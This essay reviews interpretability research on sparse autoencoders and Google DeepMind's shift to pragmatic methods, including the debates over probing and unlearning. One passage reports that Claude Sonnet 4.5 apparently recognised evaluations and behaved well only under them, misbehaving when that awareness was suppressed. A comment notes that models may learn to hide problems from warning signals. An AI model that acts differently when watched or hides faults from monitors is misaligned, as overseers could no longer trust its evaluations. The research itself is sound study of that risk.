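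In unlearning, researchers try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model without damaging the rest. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tested sparse autoencoders on this task with biology questions from a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. Switching off the relevant latents did not work, so they multiplied the latents' activations by negative numbers. Doing this to a single latent could stop the model from answering some questions correctly, with few side effects. Changing several latents removed knowledge of more topics, but the side effects were at least as large as those of an existing fine-tuning method.

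| Study | Task | Models | Authors from Nanda's team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kantamneni and colleagues | Probing | Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B | Rajamanoharan, Nanda |
| Wu and colleagues | Recognising concepts, steering | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | None |
| Farrell and colleagues | Unlearning | Gemma 2B, Gemma 2 2B | Conmy |

Smith and colleagues cite all three studies as parallel negative results, but two of them had at least one author from Nanda's team, so they are weaker evidence that outsiders had reached the same view independently. The exception was the study by Wu and colleagues, most of whom were at Stanford. Gemma Scope also made some of this criticism easier to produce. Wu and colleagues took their concepts from it, and Kantamneni and colleagues used its SAEs for their main results.

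Other results were more favourable. According to Smith and colleagues, researchers at Anthropic had found that SAE probes were slightly better at detecting biology-related misuse when each probe used a latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt. In the same month as the Google DeepMind post, *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) claimed success in unlearning, where Farrell and colleagues had reported mixed results.

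### Whether the fault lies with SAEs

Sam Marks, who had helped develop sparse feature circuits, thought the team had drawn the wrong lesson. In the comments on the team's post, he argued that even a perfect SAE might not make a sparse probe better on unfamiliar prompts. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. If they don't, he argued, the result shows a limit of interpretability in general, in a setting where he had seen little reason to expect it to help.

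Marks also argued that using a linear probe only as a classifier isn't really interpretability, because researchers learn nothing about why the probe works. On this view, dense probes outperformed SAEs without being an interpretability method, and researchers who leave SAEs for another way of explaining models may find that dense probes outperform it too.

He suggested a fairer test in which people read the latents' labels and decide which latents a classifier may use. In the earlier work on sparse feature circuits, his group used this approach to remove a classifier's reliance on gender without labelled examples that isolated gender. But he acknowledged that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well, so the task had been easier than it looked.

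A member of Google DeepMind's team replied that the probing study was only one reason for the change. SAEs had also failed on other tasks and had known technical faults, and their few successes seemed contrived. If linear probes can detect harmful intent and SAEs can't, that still counts against using SAEs to detect it.

Both arguments can be right. The study is good evidence about which tool to use for detecting harmful prompts, but it can't show whether the problem was a bad dictionary or a bad theory of how classifiers generalise. The team's later change of direction fits Marks's broader reading quite well, because the team moved away from both SAEs and the goal of fully explaining models.

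### The pragmatic turn

By July 2025, when Wiblin interviewed him, Nanda had given up hope that mechanistic interpretability would fully reverse-engineer AI models. In December, the Google DeepMind team explained its new approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team advises researchers to start with a problem that matters for the safety of future AI, then find a proxy task, something they can measure on today's models that would show progress on that problem. It recommends trying the simplest methods first, including prompting and reading the model's written reasoning. Researchers who prefer to follow their curiosity are advised to set a time limit (the team aims for two weeks) and then check the result on a task.

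The main example came from Anthropic, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests, apparently because it detected that they were tests. Jack Lindsey's group found a direction in its activations for this awareness by comparing activations on contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it, the model showed misaligned behaviour about 8% of the time. According to Google DeepMind, the best version of the direction came from a single pair of prompts, and SAEs did no better.

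Google DeepMind notes that the subtracted direction might also have contained concepts related to misalignment, in which case the intervention itself could have caused some of the bad behaviour. The company doubts this happened, but researchers need to check for it.

The team regretted how it had studied SAEs in 2024. It had measured progress by how accurately an SAE could reconstruct activations at a given sparsity, without knowing how much accuracy a useful SAE needed. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the team published its argument, Nanda said he had not learned much in the first half of that year and had learned more from trying SAEs on practical tasks. SAEs were good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but simple methods did better when researchers already knew which concept they were looking for.

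SAEs still proved useful to two scholars the team supervised, who were studying hallucinations. They found latents that seemed to indicate whether the model knew facts about a person or thing. Changing these latents could make the model invent an answer instead of admitting ignorance, or say it didn't know the answer to a simple question. Without the SAE, the scholars might not have thought to build a labelled dataset to look for this signal.

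Google DeepMind openly tried to persuade researchers outside the companies to adopt its approach, noting that simple methods need less computing and may suit them even better. If researchers took this advice, they would depend less on released dictionaries but would still need open weights for probing and steering.

The company also denied that it had changed direction to prove itself useful to Google, saying that it had a lot of freedom and that people outside AI companies had argued for similar approaches. The denial is hard to check, but the acknowledgements support the claim about outsiders. The team thanked Christopher Potts, one of the Stanford researchers behind *AxBench*, among others, for making these points earlier. Outside researchers therefore had at least some influence on the company, through work that used the company's own SAEs.

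### Defenders of full understanding

Four days after the companion piece to Google DeepMind's argument appeared, a researcher who had worked on OpenAI's sparse circuits replied in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. The researcher stressed that this was a personal view, not the OpenAI team's. The reply compared pragmatic methods to finding a software bug by printing a few values at a time, where each value gives a small clue and together they can mislead. It compared full understanding to using a debugger, which lets a programmer see what the software is doing.

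The researcher also expected the most advanced future systems to differ greatly from current models. If people don't know why a safety method works, they can't predict when it will stop working. Google DeepMind answers this kind of argument by saying that long-term research advances faster when it proceeds in shorter steps that researchers can test.

The OpenAI researcher agreed that a field needs feedback but thought ambitious work already had it. Researchers can measure whether a circuit accounts for a model's behaviour, and every existing method still scores zero on the strictest measures. A well-known 2022 study needed more than two dozen attention heads to explain one simple behaviour, and it did not explain the MLPs. OpenAI's sparse models needed about half a dozen neurons and attention channels for behaviours of similar complexity. However, OpenAI had trained new models to be easy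 to explain, while the 2022 study explained an existing one.

One commenter replied that no person could hold all the detail in a large model, so full human understanding was probably unattainable. Another argued for seeking deeper understanding, because developers who use an imperfect warning signal to improve a model may teach it to hide the problem, and deeper understanding could make the problem harder to hide.

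*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) defends basic science by comparing interpretability to glassmaking in seventeenth-century Venice. Good lenses had practical uses in spectacles and in telescopes for spotting distant ships. Galileo had no practical reason to point a telescope at the sky, but he discovered Jupiter's moons by doing so. Bau values practical work on detecting deception but thinks helping people learn from AI is more important. Bau also believes researchers should ask what thinking is.

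His example shows that curiosity can lead to great discoveries, but not how often it does. Google DeepMind's team accepts that some people should do curiosity-driven research, though its members disagree about how much. The team thinks researchers already do too much because they enjoy it, but gives no figures for how researchers divide their time.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* criticises the new approach for judging interpretability against methods that avoid its drawbacks by never looking inside a model. Researchers will then keep whatever beats those methods, even if it teaches them little about the model. This is a real risk for anyone who wants understanding for its own sake, but it matters less to someone who needs a reliable monitor. Google DeepMind also allows tasks that test understanding, such as predicting how a change to the prompt will affect the model.

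None of these arguments depends on SAEs. Bau was defending curiosity in general. The OpenAI researcher mainly favoured training sparse models, although the essay also listed Anthropic's circuit tracing and a variant of the SAE as promising. Someone could therefore reject the pragmatic turn and still agree with Google DeepMind that the field had put too much effort into ordinary SAEs.

Another commenter said the disappointment had been foreseeable for years and blamed the field's admiration for certain people, naming Chris Olah. That would attribute the popularity of SAEs to prestige rather than to free tools or independent interest. Prestige may well have played a part, since *Towards Monosemanticity* prompted a lot of work before Google DeepMind released any SAEs.

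### Why the team released more SAEs

Google DeepMind announced Gemma Scope 2 less than three weeks after arguing for the pragmatic approach. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team acknowledged that it was doing less basic research on such tools but hoped others would still find them useful. Google DeepMind's official announcement presented the release as a way to accelerate AI safety research.

The two positions are compatible. The team had decided that designing better SAEs was a poor use of its own time, but it still considered SAEs useful for investigating unexpected behaviour.

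Timing probably mattered too. Google DeepMind's technical paper is dated 16 September 2025, so much of the work was probably finished before the December posts. The March 2025 post already described two of the improvements in the release, fine-tuning on chats and a penalty for latents that fire too often. It also called a third, Matryoshka training, an optimistic sign.

If the field was over-invested in SAEs, the release could have eased the problem or made it worse. Groups that already wanted SAEs no longer had to train their own, but others may have started projects they would otherwise have skipped. Only the second effect would count as changing the direction of research, and nobody has measured it.

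### After the turn

Anthropic's best-known interpretability tools of 2026, such as emotion vectors, the Jacobian lens and natural language autoencoders, were not SAEs. This fits the shift towards near-term safety work that Lindsey described, but Google DeepMind did not necessarily cause that shift, since it took its main example from Lindsey's group and thanked him for making some of the same points earlier.

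The two companies also work somewhat differently. According to Google DeepMind, Lindsey finds measurable tasks useful for checking a result but less helpful for finding one. A project he supervised began with the vague question of what the "Assistant" that a chatbot plays is. After a month or two, the researchers found that the largest pattern of variation in the activations corresponded to the Assistant role. They did not ask whether strengthening it would make a model harder to manipulate until after this finding.

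Anthropic continued to publish work on SAEs, including a Fellows' project in June 2026. OpenAI had moved to sparse models before Google DeepMind's December posts.

Neuronpedia's menus reflected the wider range of methods. By June 2026, its *gemma-3-12b* page marked natural language autoencoders and a tool based on the Assistant pattern as new, and also offered an attention head viewer alongside Gemma Scope 2.

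Many outside groups kept working on SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, challenged the *AxBench* result in May. They used supervised examples to help select and label latents, and SAEs then performed nearly as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small number of extra parameters. Poorly chosen or badly labelled latents may therefore partly explain the original failure.

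Jørgensen and Hansen call their work a partial rebuttal, which seems right. Their best result relied on some labelled examples, and the main advantage of SAEs is that they don't require any. Even if SAEs matched fine-tuning, they would still be behind prompting in the original ranking.

Two papers from September 2026, *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* and *Neuralyzing the Trace*, also still used SAEs for unlearning, almost two years after the study by Farrell and colleagues. If these projects took about five months, the average in the survey of work on large models, they began after both of Google DeepMind's announcements.

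The pragmatic approach also attracted attention quickly. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) listed pragmatic interpretability as a separate research agenda. It associated Amodei and Been Kim, among others, with the agenda, so the label was not limited to people who had recently adopted Nanda's view.

There seems to be no yearly count of SAE papers to show how the total changed. Google DeepMind referred to a surge of recent work, which suggests growth during 2025, after the team's announcement in March, but the company was explaining why it had made more SAEs. The outside papers and the new suites for Qwen models rule out a collapse in 2026, but they can't establish a trend.

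The number of SAE papers could rise even as interest in SAEs fell, because the whole field was growing. At three venues, the number of papers in the field rose 3.7-fold in 2025, so 10 SAE papers in 2024 would have had to become 37 to keep the same share.

Outside researchers therefore kept working on SAEs after the team lost confidence in them. It's harder to tell whether free tools or independent interest kept that work going, because Google DeepMind never stopped providing the tools.
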